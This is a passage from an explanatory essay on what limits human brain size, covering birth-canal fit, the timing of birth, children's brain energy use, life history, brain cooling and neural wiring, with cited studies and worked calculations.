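with h for the height of the bell curve at the cliff's edge and s for the share of births that succeed. The right-hand side is what the successful births gain if everyone's fit becomes slightly tighter. The left-hand side is what the population loses through the extra births that go over the edge. This is the condition B′ = C′ in another form.

| Fitness gained per standard deviation (b) | Births that fail at the best average |
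|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 4.5% |

So even a population with the best average fit between baby and pelvis has some obstructed births. If b is 5%, the average birth lies about two standard deviations short of the edge. A looser fit would prevent some of the 2% of births that are obstructed, but nearly all the others would involve smaller babies or mothers with weaker pelvic floors. Because obstructed births result from variation, they would persist even after thousands more generations of selection.

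The model also explains how birth can limit head size without being an absolute barrier. A small increase in head size causes a few more births to fail, and a larger one causes many more. In the 5% case, tightening the average fit by a tenth of a standard deviation raises failures from 2.0% to about 2.6%. The model doesn't identify what keeps the canal small. The calculation would be the same whether the cause was muscles, posture or the pelvic floor.

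### Caesarean sections as a test

Caesarean sections remove the cliff, because mothers and babies who would have died now survive and can pass on any genes for large heads or narrow canals. Mitteroecker's team predicted that mismatches would therefore become more common. In the simplified model, if surgery rescues every obstructed birth, b is 5%, and 40% of the variation in fit is inherited, births that need rescuing rise from 2.0% to about 2.3% in two generations. That is fast for evolution, but it would be hard to see in hospital records.

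Rising caesarean rates can't confirm the prediction, because many of the operations are done for reasons other than a stuck head. Grunstra notes that rates rise with wealth, and that doctors also operate for financial reasons or from fear of being sued. Even a diagnosis of obstructed labour is unreliable, since hospitals may use it for labour that is merely slow.

Food can also change the fit between baby and pelvis within a single generation. Poor nutrition in childhood leaves some women with a small pelvis, while obesity and diabetes in pregnancy can produce very large babies. Both happen where girls grow up hungry and then eat a rich diet as adults. Similarly, bad weather and food shortage stunted the growth of wild sika deer in Japan, and a few years later several of them died with normal-sized fetuses stuck in their birth canals. A real rise in mismatches would therefore not by itself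 be evidence of genetic change.

Another objection is that larger newborns survive better only up to a point. Very small ones can also have difficult births because they settle in the wrong position, but medicine keeps many small babies alive. If size now matters less for survival, caesareans may have removed the sharp drop in survival among babies too large for the pelvis at about the time when the advantage of being larger weakened, and the predicted change would be smaller. Testing the prediction properly would require measuring heads and pelvises over several generations and separating inherited changes from those caused by diet.

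### A newborn head 10% larger

If a newborn's head were 10% larger in volume but the same shape, its cross-section would be 6.6% larger, because area rises as the two-thirds power of volume. The human cephalopelvic proportion would rise from 0.82 to about 0.87. The average head would still fit through the inlet, but more of the births with the tightest fit would fail.

An inlet 6.6% wider would restore the old proportion. If hips widened by the same percentage, the whole body would use about a third of 1% more energy in walking, based on Stansfield's figures. The effect on the pelvic floor could be more serious, but nobody has yet estimated how it would change the number of surviving children. However, pelvic width is heritable and apparently linked to head width, so the birth canal could change to some extent along with the head.

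Childbirth can explain a limit on the size of a newborn's head much more easily than a limit on the size of the adult brain. At birth, a human brain is only about 20 to 30% of its adult size. An adult brain 10% larger would need about 135 cm³ of extra tissue, and if all of it grew after birth, the newborn's head would be no larger.

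## Newborns and childhood: growth records, brain scans and life histories

Adult brain size is the product of two numbers, and the birth canal limits only the first:

adult brain = brain at birth × growth after birth

Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, give a human newborn's brain a volume of 350 to 400 cm³. They put a chimpanzee's at about 40% of its adult size, or 160 cm³ if the adult brain is 400 cm³. Taking 375 cm³ for the human newborn,

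human: 375 × 3.6 = 1,350 cm³

chimpanzee: 160 × 2.5 = 400 cm³

The human brain is 2.3 times as large as the chimpanzee's at birth and 3.4 times as large in adulthood, so most of the proportional difference already exists at birth. If a human newborn's brain grew only 2.5-fold, the adult brain would be about 940 cm³, close to the average for *Homo erectus* in Java and China.

Adult brains could be 10% larger without any increase in brain size at birth if the brain grew nearly 4-fold after birth instead of 3.6-fold. But other people would have to provide the extra food for this growth, and the child might take longer to grow up.

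### How early are humans born?

Biologists place newborn mammals on a scale from altricial to precocial. Altricial young, such as mice, are born in litters after a short pregnancy, usually hairless and with closed eyes. Precocial young, such as foals, can see, hear and move about almost at once. Most monkeys and apes are closer to the precocial end. Human babies have open eyes and working ears, but they cannot walk or cling to their mothers. The zoologist Adolf Portmann called this secondary altriciality, because human helplessness evolved from ancestors with more capable young.

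Portmann estimated that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for the baby's brain to be as developed at birth as a chimpanzee's. He thought early birth was useful because the infant spent those months learning in the outside world instead of the womb. Most later estimates of how many months early a human baby is born are much smaller.

| Basis of comparison with other apes | Length of pregnancy needed (months) |
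|---|---|
| Portmann's estimate | 18–21 |
| Share of adult brain size present at birth | about 16 |
| Length predicted from brain size, body mass and way of life | 11 |
| Stage of brain development at birth | 10.7 |
| Actual human pregnancy | about 9 |

The 11-month estimate comes from work that Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) review in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. The estimate of about 16 months relies on the share of adult brain size present at birth, which is misleading because a larger adult brain lowers that share even if the newborn is the same. A newborn brain of 375 cm³ is 28% of a modern adult's but would be 39% of an average *Homo erectus* adult's, almost the same share as in chimpanzees.

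In *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) used data from 140 species of placental mammals to compare the change in each trait, on each branch of the family tree, with the change expected from random drift. The share of adult brain size present at birth fell faster on the human branch than on any other. Newborn brains had become slightly larger and pregnancies slightly longer since the common ancestor with chimpanzees, at rates close to those expected from drift, so the share fell mainly because adult brains became so large.

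The team then compared brain development directly, using an existing model based on 18 mammals that places events such as the formation of neurons on a scale from 0 to 1. Humans are born at 0.695 on this scale, and the other great apes between 0.728 and 0.756. Only 13 of 215 events moved from before birth to after it during hominin evolution, and most of those were the start of myelination, the insulation of nerve fibres, in particular parts of the brain.

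The model calculates these dates from adult brain size and length of pregnancy, so its reconstruction of extinct hominins assumes that larger brains develop more slowly. The team did not observe this in the hominins themselves, but observations of living newborns suggest the same conclusion. In their first 30 days, captive chimpanzees differed from human babies in muscle tone but not in the other 24 traits compared on a standard test of newborn behaviour. Great apes are also less mature at birth than monkeys, according to the University of Zurich, so humans are an extreme case of a wider pattern.

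Burkart and colleagues use premature babies to test Portmann's idea that early experience outside the womb is an advantage. In a study of 1.2 million Danish children, those born earlier had lower school grades at 15 or 16, even after the researchers allowed for illness and family background. Among 227,403 of the boys, those born earlier also had lower IQ scores at 18. This is good evidence that more stimulation sooner isn't always better. But a baby born after 30 weeks of pregnancy has an unfinished body as well as an unfinished brain, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether birth at nine months is better than birth at eleven.

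### Does the mother's energy supply set the date of birth?

Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, according to Dunsworth and colleagues, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and bonobos and 37 to 38 in gorillas and orangutans. That is 37 days longer than expected for the mother's weight. If the pelvis had forced humans to be born early, pregnancy should have been shorter than expected. Human newborns also have brains 47% larger than those of newborn gorillas.

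The team proposed that birth happens when the mother reaches the limit of the energy she can supply. People can sustain only about 2 to 2.5 times their resting metabolic rate for months at a time. In the measurements that the team relied on, pregnant women reached about twice their pre-pregnancy resting rate by the sixth month and then levelled off, while the energy needs of the fetus rose at an increasing rate. Another month of pregnancy would have pushed the mother past 2.1 times her resting rate, which the team took as the limit. After birth, the infant grows more slowly than it would have in the womb, and the mother's total energy use stays near the limit without passing it.

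The figure of 2.1 came from a study of 12 British women. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) combined 12 studies covering 303 women from eight countries. The highest averages in late pregnancy ranged from 1.86 to 2.39 times the resting rate, and in four studies they were above 2.1 by week 36. On average, the women's energy needs rose steadily without levelling off. A group of 12 Dutch women had one of the lowest averages, 1.86, and should have been able to carry their babies for longer, but only one delivered late.

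This is a serious problem for a fixed limit of 2.1, though the studies used different methods and two of them lacked measurements from before pregnancy. Cordey and colleagues also calculate that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kg to push its mother past the limit, whereas the average newborn in the studies weighed 3.35 kg. That calculation is less persuasive because they attribute the whole rise in the mother's energy needs to the fetus, although her own heavier body accounts for part of it. At week 36, the British women needed 2,903 kcal a day, only 134 kcal less than the limit of 3,037, which is 2.1 times their original resting rate.

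Energy probably has some influence on when birth happens. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* reports that twins come earlier than single babies, triplets earlier than twins and quadruplets earlier still, though a crowded womb could also explain this. Premature birth is also more common in women who were thin before pregnancy or who had another baby recently. The pelvis matters too. If a newborn's brain were 40% of modern adult size, it would be 540 cm³, and if the head kept the same shape, the cephalopelvic proportion (the size of the head relative to the birth canal) would rise from 0.82 to about 1.05.

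None of this depends directly on adult brain size. But a mother uses more energy while breastfeeding than while pregnant, so she still has to supply the energy for brain growth that happens after birth instead of before it.

### How much energy a child's brain uses

Researchers once thought that the brain's share of the body's energy use was highest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) gives older estimates of 87% of resting energy in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old. Researchers made those estimates by assuming that a gram of brain uses the same amount of energy at every age.

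PET scans showed that it does not. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined earlier PET measurements of glucose use per gram with MRI measurements of brain size. For each age, they calculated

brain's share = (glucose per gram of brain × grams of brain) / (body's energy use, expressed as grams of glucose)

They did this once with the body's resting energy on the bottom line and once with its total daily needs.

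| | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resting energy at birth | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Share of resting energy at the childhood peak | 66.3% | 65.0% |
| Share of daily energy at birth | 35.4% | 38.7% |
| Share of daily energy at the childhood peak | 43.3% | 43.8% |

The brain's share of the body's energy use peaks at about age four. Its total glucose use peaks at about five, at twice the adult level, according to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014). By then the brain has nearly finished growing. Its high consumption comes mostly from synapses, the connections between neurons, which are far more numerous in childhood than later. Compared with adulthood, a gram of cortex uses about 30% less glucose at birth and about twice as much in early childhood.

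The PET data came from only 29 children and 7 adults. Because the scans involve radiation, researchers cannot give them to healthy children solely for research, so these were patients whose doctors had ordered a scan and then found nothing obviously wrong. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity*, describe an independent check that compared blood flow to the brain with the heart's total output and also showed a peak in early childhood.

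Some of this glucose may not become energy. Kuzawa and Blair cite evidence that children's brains take up more glucose than they burn with oxygen and may use some of it to build synapses. If so, 66% is right for the fuel the brain takes from the body but too high for the energy it releases. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* disputes that this excess exists in childhood.

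Kuzawa and colleagues also compared the brain's share with how fast children gain weight. From infancy to puberty, children gained weight more slowly as the brain's share rose and faster as it fell. Weight gain was slowest at about the age when the share peaked. Human children gain weight 30 to 100 times more slowly than non-primate mammals of similar size. The team concluded that the body grows slowly in childhood to free energy for the brain.

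### Does the brain slow the body's growth?

Two curves can mirror each other because both follow a child's age. The same hormones might slow the body's growth at four and speed it up later, while synapses form and disappear on a separate schedule. The data came from different groups of children, so the comparison cannot show whether a child whose brain uses more energy grows more slowly than other children. Kuzawa and Blair acknowledge that almost nobody has measured how much brain energy use differs between children.

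Another difficulty is that the brain's share is calculated from the energy the whole body uses. A child who grows slowly has a small body, which uses less energy, so the brain's share is larger. Slow growth would therefore raise the share somewhat even if the brain had no effect on the body.

The energy in new tissue is also small compared with what the brain uses. Suppose that a four-year-old needs 1,300 kcal a day and gains 2 kg a year, and that each gram of new tissue takes 5 kcal to build, which is generous. Growth then uses

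2,000 × 5 / 365 = 27 kcal a day

while the brain, at 43% of the total, uses about 560. If the brain were 10% larger and equally active, it would need another 56 kcal a day. The child could stop growing altogether and save only half of that.

Slow growth saves energy mostly by keeping the body small. By Kleiber's law, a 16 kg mammal uses about 560 kcal a day at rest and a 24 kg mammal about 760. A child who stays at the lower weight for longer therefore saves up to 200 kcal a day, enough to fuel a substantial amount of brain tissue. This makes Kuzawa and colleagues' explanation plausible, but the saving would depend more on the child's size than on its growth rate that year.

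According to Judaš and colleagues, the anthropologist Barry Bogin instead argues that childhood evolved because it allowed mothers to have more children. Human mothers wean early, and other people help feed the weaned child, so the mother can become pregnant again. A small, slow-growing child needs little food, which would help even if its brain were no larger than an ape's. Bogin sees the longer time for learning and brain growth as a secondary benefit. The two explanations are compatible, and the growth data fit both.

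### What fossils show about growth

An infant's fossil braincase gives its brain size at death, and its teeth can give its age. Enamel forms in thin daily layers, which researchers can count under a microscope, starting from a line that marks birth. The brain size and age together give a single point on a growth curve.

To interpret the brain size of a fossil infant, researchers need to know the size it would have reached in adulthood, which they can only estimate. For example, a hypothetical *Homo erectus* infant with a brain of 600 cm³ could have had anywhere between 49 and 77% of its adult brain size, because adults from Java and China ranged from 780 to 1,225 cm³. The lower percentage would suggest a much longer period of remaining growth than the higher one. Newborns are even harder to study because so few survive as fossils, so researchers mostly infer their brain size from that of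 adults.

Even so, researchers partly agree on when fast brain growth after birth began. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* describes it as probably absent in *Australopithecus* and present in early *Homo erectus*, along with a larger adult brain. Burkart and colleagues also place its start millions of years after hominins began to walk upright, and they take this as evidence that upright walking did not trigger it.

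Cordey and colleagues favor an earlier date for the first helpless newborns. They cite simulated births in which an australopith baby's head fit the mother's pelvis about as tightly as in living people, and infer that australopiths were already born with undeveloped brains. Gómez-Robles and colleagues consider such claims hard to confirm or refute.

Both dates could be right, since a brain can be small at birth without growing fast afterwards. If an australopith was born with 30% of an adult brain of 446 cm³, it had 134 cm³ at birth and needed to add 312 cm³. A living human adds about 975 cm³. An australopith could have grown its brain slowly and still finished in a few years, but a human growing at that rate would take about three times as long. Fast brain growth in infancy may therefore have evolved because adult brains had become so large.

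### The fitness cost of growing up late

The brain reaches its adult volume at around age six, but most women have their first child more than ten years later. Girls spend those years growing physically and learning. If a larger brain lengthens this period, it reduces fitness, because more girls die before having children and the survivors have fewer years in which to have them.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose women have a child every 3.5 years from their first birth until they are 40, and 1% of young women die each year before their first birth. The table follows girls from age 19.

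| Age at first birth | Share who live to that age | Births by 40 for those who do | Average births per girl | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100% | 6.0 | 6.0 | |
| 20 | 99% | 5.7 | 5.7 | −6% |
| 21 | 98% | 5.4 | 5.3 | −11% |

A delay of one year reduces a woman's births by nearly 6%, mainly because it shortens her reproductive life. A delay of one month would reduce them by about 0.5%. The loss would be greater in a growing population, since children born earlier have their own children sooner.

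A year's delay would be a much greater disadvantage than the 1.25% of an adult's energy that a 10% larger brain would use. But nobody knows whether a brain 10% larger would cause a delay, or how long it would be. Mammal species with larger brains tend to breed later, but differences that evolved between species over millions of years are poor evidence of how a slight difference in brain size would affect two sisters.

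A larger brain could also make up for the delay. In the example, a woman who starts a year late offsets the delay if her children are 6% more likely to survive, if she goes on having children until she is a little over 41, or if she has a child every 3.3 years instead of every 3.5.

### The grey ceiling

Late maturity and infrequent births can reduce an individual's share of descendants and also threaten the whole population. Isler and van Schaik argued that above a certain brain size, an ape without help raising its young would have too few surviving offspring to replace itself. They called this limit the grey ceiling, after grey matter. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* gives their estimate as about 700 cm³.

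To keep a population from shrinking, the average female who reaches adulthood must have at least two offspring that also reach it. The next table uses invented figures for females who can breed until they are 40.

| | First birth | Years between births | Births | Share of young that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller brain, no help | 15 | 6 | 4.2 | 48% |
| Larger brain, no help | 18 | 7 | 3.1 | 64% |
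| Larger brain, with help | 18 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 32% |

If half the young survive to adulthood, the first and third populations can persist and the second dies out. The ceiling depends on how many young die, so it would be lower where predators were common and higher where food was plentiful. An estimate of 700 cm³ is also an extrapolation, because no living ape except humans has an average brain that large.

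*Homo habilis* had an average brain volume of 609 cm³, and none of the six skulls in Tattersall's compilation reached 700. *Homo ergaster*, at Turkana about 1.6 million years ago, averaged 825. If the estimated ceiling for mothers without help is roughly right, mothers were getting regular help by then. *Homo naledi* was well below the ceiling, so its mothers could have managed without help, though they may still have had it.

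### Help from fathers, grandmothers and others

Allomaternal care is food and care that anyone other than the mother gives to the young. It can raise the grey ceiling in two ways. A mother who gets food from others can support a more demanding child, and she can wean it sooner because others will go on feeding it.

*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* reports that people have shorter intervals between births than chimpanzees do, despite growing slowly, and that adult hunter-gatherers die at lower rates than adult chimpanzees. Women get food from men and grandmothers, among others. *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* adds that women nurse one another's babies in almost all forager societies, while great apes never do.

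The evidence from other species is mixed. Heldstab and colleagues report that among mammals, larger brains are associated with care from the breeding male but not with care from other helpers. They suggest that breeding males provide more reliable help. A brain needs energy every day, but an older sibling may help in a good year and then leave, or keep the food in a bad one.

*Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* argues that the link between helpers and brain size does not hold in primates, the group that matters most here. Marmosets and tamarins rely heavily on helpers, yet they have small brains for their size. They also have the highest reproductive output of any primates, so the help seems to have let them have more babies rather than larger brains.

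That objection is strong against the claim that help with raising young makes brains larger, but weaker against the claim that an ape needed such help before its brain could grow much beyond 700 cm³, because removing a limit on brain size does not by itself make brains grow. Burkart and colleagues argue for the second claim, and they think help came before the largest increases in brain size. Fossils do not yet establish the order, because skeletons give no direct evidence of who fed whom, and help, large brains and helpless babies would each have made the others easier to sustain.

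The grey ceiling is a poor explanation for why human brains stopped growing at their present size. Hunter-gatherer populations can increase faster than chimpanzee populations, so they could have had somewhat fewer children without dying out.

Natural selection could still have stopped brains from getting larger in a population that was in no danger of dying out. If one woman's larger-brained children matured a year later than her neighbours' children and did no better in life, her descendants would make up a shrinking share of the population even while it grew. More help would not necessarily change this, because her neighbours could use the same help to have another baby. Help would favour larger brains only if a family left more descendants by feeding a larger-brained child than by feeding an additional one.

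## Heat, signal delay and wiring: calculations from physics

Nearly all the energy a brain uses becomes heat. An adult brain gives off about 17 watts inside a closed skull, and if a larger brain could not get rid of its heat, extra food and help with children would not make it viable. Physics also limits how fast signals travel through a brain and how compact its wiring can be. These limits would remain even if mothers could give birth to and feed babies with much larger brains.

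### The radiator hypothesis

Hominins walked upright for at least 1.5 million years before their brains grew much. Falk (1990), in *Brain evolution in Homo*, proposed that heat explains the delay. The idea came partly from her car mechanic, who told her that an engine can only be as big as its radiator can cool.

When people lie down, blood leaves the head mainly through the jugular veins in the neck. When they stand, gravity changes the pressure in those veins, and most of the blood drains into a network of veins around the spine instead. Falk argued that hominins that stood upright all day needed good routes from the skull to this network, and she found signs of two such routes in fossils.

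One route was a channel at the back of the skull, the occipital/marginal sinus, which leaves a groove in the bone. It was enlarged in all six *Australopithecus afarensis* specimens from Hadar in Ethiopia that were complete enough to check, and in all seven robust australopiths, a heavy-jawed group whose brains stayed small. It was enlarged in only one of six gracile (more lightly built) australopiths from South Africa and in 6% of 211 modern people.

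The other route was a network of small veins, the emissary veins, which pass through holes in the skull. Falk counted the holes for two of these veins, one behind the ear and one near the top of the head. Both holes became more common as brains grew, from the gracile australopiths to living people. In robust australopiths they were about as rare as in apes.

These veins may also cool the brain. The physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues recorded which way blood flowed through the same two veins in volunteers. When the volunteers were cold, blood flowed slowly out of the skull or not at all. When exercise had overheated them, blood flowed quickly inwards from the sweating scalp. Falk concluded that as this network spread, it removed a limit heat had placed on brain size.

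The fossil evidence is thin because the samples are small and two holes are used as a proxy for a much larger system of veins. Larger brains need more blood, so brain growth could have caused the veins to multiply. Falk's argument also depends on placing the Hadar hominins on the robust side of the family tree, which she acknowledges is controversial. If they were ancestors of *Homo* instead, our lineage once had the large channel and later lost it.

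### Do people cool their brains separately?

Some mammals can keep their brains cooler than the blood leaving the heart. In cats and sheep, blood on its way to the brain passes through a mesh of small arteries, the carotid rete, and loses heat to cool blood returning from the nose. Humans have no such mesh. *Brain Temperature* adds that the human face and nose are small relative to the brain, and that much of the brain's blood arrives through the vertebral arteries, which have no contact with cool venous blood.

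The same paper accepts that cool blood from the scalp can enter the skull through the emissary veins. Some arteries also run for 15 to 20 cm over the surface of the brain before entering the tissue, so the blood in them could lose some heat on the way. The dispute is mainly about how much these two effects cool the brain.

Direct measurements are scarce because researchers can rarely put a thermometer in a living person's brain. Many measured eardrum temperature instead, and Falk describes a debate about whether it matches deep brain temperature. In one conscious patient, a fluid-filled space deep in the brain was 0.5 °C warmer than the oesophagus, whose temperature is close to that of arterial blood. In another patient, the membrane covering the front of the brain was 1.0 °C cooler than the oesophagus. Both results could be right if the brain is cool at the surface and warm in the middle,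 and Falk argues that the surface is the part most at risk. But two patients are very little evidence that cooling through these veins protects a whole brain.

The brain may also need less protection from heat than Falk assumed. *Body water conservation through selective brain cooling by the carotid rete* describes goats whose brains stayed at 42.5 °C for an hour without apparent harm, and reports that heat damages the gut more easily. Wild mammals with a carotid rete don't always cool their brains when their bodies are hot, which suggests that protecting the brain is not the rete's main purpose.

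### How much warmer is a larger brain?

In *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, Karbowski (2009) calculated how brain size affects brain temperature by comparing the heat that neurons produce with the heat that blood carries away. Falk did not calculate this effect.

Most of the heat in Karbowski's model comes from pumps in the neurons' membranes. Sodium rushes into a neuron when it fires, and the pumps push it out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions removed. He estimated from measurements of glucose use that human neurons fire about 1.7 times a second on average. At that rate, the pumps in the brain's grey matter produce 5.4 watts of heat.

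Blood enters the brain slightly cooler than the tissue and leaves warmer. In a human-sized brain, heat lost through the scalp affects only the outermost few millimetres, so deeper tissue depends on blood for cooling. Its temperature settles where the blood removes heat as fast as the neurons produce it:

temperature above blood = heat produced / (blood flow × heat capacity of blood)

In the human case, about 10.5 cm³ of blood flows through the brain each second, and each cubic centimetre takes up 4.03 joules for every degree it warms. This gives

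5.4 / (10.5 × 4.03) = 0.13 °C

The results for other mammals show how little size matters.

| Animal | Grey matter (cm³) | Heat from pumps (watts) | Deep brain compared with blood (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.11 | 0.003 | −0.03 |
| Rat | 0.42 | 0.008 | +0.09 |
| Cat | 15.2 | 0.27 | +0.25 |
| Macaque | 50 | 0.53 | +0.16 |
| Human | 680 | 5.41 | +0.13 |

The pumps in a human brain produce ten times as much heat as those in a macaque's, but the human brain is no warmer. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, explains that energy use and blood flow per cubic centimetre of cortex both fall by about 11% each time brain volume doubles. Total heat and total blood flow therefore rise together, and the temperature stays the same. Karbowski concludes that heat does not significantly restrict brain size, and that brains could in principle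 weigh more than 5 kg.

### The assumptions behind the result

5.4 watts is too low for the whole brain. It leaves out white matter, which consists mostly of long connecting fibres, and the heat that cells release as they turn glucose into ATP. If the brain's full 17 watts go into the same equation, deep tissue is 0.40 °C warmer than blood, which is closer to the difference of about 0.5 °C that Falk cites from measurements in monkeys and humans. The correction does not affect the main conclusion, because brain size still cancels out.

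The most important assumption is that blood flow rises in proportion to heat production. If a brain doubled in size and its total blood flow stayed the same, its deep tissue would be 0.8 °C warmer than blood instead of 0.4. That is still safe, since Karbowski puts the threshold for brain damage at about 42 °C, or 5 °C above normal. The ratio of heat production to blood flow would have to rise about twelvefold to reach that threshold. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, thinks blood supply is unlikely to limit brain size, because the heart and vessels could evolve to deliver more. Fossils may eventually offer a check, since *From fossils to mind* describes how researchers estimate blood flow from bony canals and the marks that vessels leave inside the skull.

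Karbowski also assumes that blood reaches the brain at a constant 36.6 °C and that the surrounding air is 20 °C. Someone running in the midday sun may have much warmer blood, which would warm the brain too. He acknowledges that the safety margin shrinks in hot surroundings. But by his equation, hotter blood warms small and large brains by the same amount.

The radiator hypothesis has a serious problem, because veins that cooled the brain would have helped any hominin that overheated, whatever its brain size. It is therefore unclear why lacking them would have kept brains small. A larger brain would also add little to the heat the body has to lose. A brain 10% larger would add about 1.5 watts to the roughly 90 watts that a resting man gives off.

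### Climate and body temperature

Heat could still have influenced brain size indirectly, but researchers disagree about whether it favoured larger or smaller brains. Falk thought heat held brain growth back until better cooling evolved. Konrad Fiałkowski, whose work she discusses, argued that heat favoured larger brains, because hunting in hot weather would have made individual neurons less reliable, and a brain with spare neurons and connections could keep working when some of them failed. More recently, Stibel argued that warm climates made large brains harder to sustain.

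In Lingam's feeding model, a warmer body can support more neurons. This doesn't conflict with Stibel's account, because the model concerns body temperature, not climate, and people keep nearly the same body temperature in cold and warm climates. The model assumes that each extra degree raises energy needs by about 8% and food intake by about 21%. The food intake estimate comes from warm-blooded land vertebrates in general, because no figure for primates was available. Nobody knows whether early hominins had a different body temperature from ours, so the model shows only that a difference of a degree or two could have mattered.

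If skulls from cold periods are larger on average, overheating is only one possible reason. Cold also changes which foods are available, and people in cold places tend to have larger bodies. Dating is also difficult, because the climate could swing from warm to cold and back within the margin of error of many skulls' ages. A correlation would be more convincing if it appeared within each of several regions and remained after researchers allowed for body size. Even then, it would not show that brains were overheating, which Karbowski's calculation makes unlikely. The work of keeping the whole body cool might still matter.

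### Longer paths and slower signals

A larger brain has longer connections, so signals take more time to cross it. The delay is

delay = path length / speed

Signal speed depends on the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals. Karbowski gives 2.3 millimetres per millisecond for an axon one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide without myelin, the insulation that makes signals travel faster. According to Hofman, the fastest insulated axons carry signals across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Crossing 100 millimetres in 5 milliseconds would require a speed of 20 millimetres per millisecond.

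The table applies these two speeds to a 100 mm path in a human brain and to the corresponding path in larger brains of the same shape. Doubling a brain's volume makes every path 26% longer.

| Brain | Path (mm) | Delay without insulation (milliseconds) | Delay with insulation (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present size | 100 | 43 | 5.0 |
| 10% larger | 103 | 45 | 5.2 |
| Twice as large | 126 | 55 | 6.3 |

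A brain 10% larger would have delays only about 3% longer. The effect on thinking is hard to estimate. Some of what the brain does depends on precise timing, but Hofman suggests that the slowest axons may carry information in how often they fire, in which case a few extra milliseconds would matter less.

Thicker axons could restore the lost speed, but they take up room. In an uninsulated axon, speed rises with the square root of width, so the axon would have to be 59% wider to carry signals 26% faster. It would also be longer, so it would take up 3.2 times its original volume in a brain only twice as large. Insulated axons need less extra room because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width, so each one would only double in volume. But a larger brain also has more neurons to connect. Thicker axons also use more energy. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*,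 the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40% faster.

Smaller neurons would shorten the paths, but very thin axons are unreliable. Neurons produce signals by opening channels in their membranes, and these channels sometimes open by accident. A thin axon has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. Karbowski estimated that heat would become dangerous only at about 0.026 micrometres, so noise would stop axons from shrinking long before heat did.

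### White matter grows faster than grey

Larger brains devote a larger share of their volume to wiring because their connections are longer and more numerous. Hofman compared monkeys, apes and humans and found that grey matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter to the power 1.241. Doubling a brain's volume therefore multiplies its grey matter by 1.98 and its white matter by 2.36. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. Hofman's curve predicts that it would make up about half of a 3,000 cm³ primate brain and 65% of a 10,000 cm³ one.

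The increase would be much steeper if larger brains kept all their advantages. Karbowski, in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex*, considers a brain that gains more specialised areas as it grows, keeps them equally well connected and does not let signals take longer. With G for the volume of grey matter, W for white matter, K for the number of areas, Q for how likely two areas are to be connected and τ for the average delay between them, he finds that

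W / G is proportional to G^−0.1 × K³ × Q^1.5 / τ²

If the number of areas doubled and the other terms on the right-hand side of the equation stayed the same, the ratio of white to grey matter would increase eightfold. In humans it would rise from about 0.7 to more than 5, so most of the brain would be wiring.

As real brains get larger, signals take longer to cross them and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. By Karbowski's scaling rules, doubling the grey matter lowers the chance of a direct connection between two neurons by about 43%, although the areas they belong to stay almost as well connected to each other. Folding shortens the paths between neurons, and neurons with related functions sit close together. Hofman estimates that each small module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, so that a signal can get from one module to any other in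 about two steps.

Large brains may lose some cognitive ability if they have too few long connections. Scientific American reports a brain-scanning study in which people with more direct links between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and another study of 29 healthy people in which those with faster and more direct communication between areas had better working memory. Both findings are correlations within our own species.

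### How large could a primate brain be?

Hofman estimates that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, which is 2.6 times the present human average and about twice the volume of the largest late Ice Age skulls. By his estimate, this is the size at which the cortex and its wiring begin to crowd out the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum and brain stem.

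A simplified version of the calculation shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose that a 1,400 cm³ human brain is half cortical grey matter and one-third white matter. By Hofman's growth rates, each extra cubic centimetre of brain then consists of

grey matter: 0.985 × 0.50 = 0.49 cm³

white matter: 1.241 × 0.33 = 0.41 cm³

everything else: 0.10 cm³

As the brain grows, white matter takes up more of each added cubic centimetre. At about 3,450 cm³ it takes up all of the added volume, and beyond that size the other parts of the brain shrink.

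The turning point is sensitive to small differences in the starting values. If white matter makes up 35% of the human brain instead of one-third, the turning point falls to about 2,800 cm³. Past the turning point, the other parts of the brain shrink slowly at first. With the original values, they would still be larger in a 5,000 cm³ brain than they are now. The peak in their volume is therefore a weak reason to think ability would peak at the same brain size.

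Hofman also describes a different calculation that gives 2,800 cm³. As the cortex folds more tightly, the openings through which nerve fibres enter and leave the folds eventually become narrower. Beyond 2,800 cm³, their total area would fall even as the cortex kept growing. He also cites an analysis by Cochrane and colleagues in which heat and energy supply were unlikely to restrict the human brain until it reached at least ten times its present size.

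The estimates of 2,800 and 3,500 cm³ extend trends from living primates to brains roughly 1.6 to 2 times as large as the largest late Ice Age ones, and assume that larger brains would follow the same design. Much larger brains do work in other mammals. An elephant's weighs about 5 kg, and Karbowski gives about 10 kg for a sperm whale's. But neurons in those brains are less densely packed, so they don't show how a human brain would perform at that weight.

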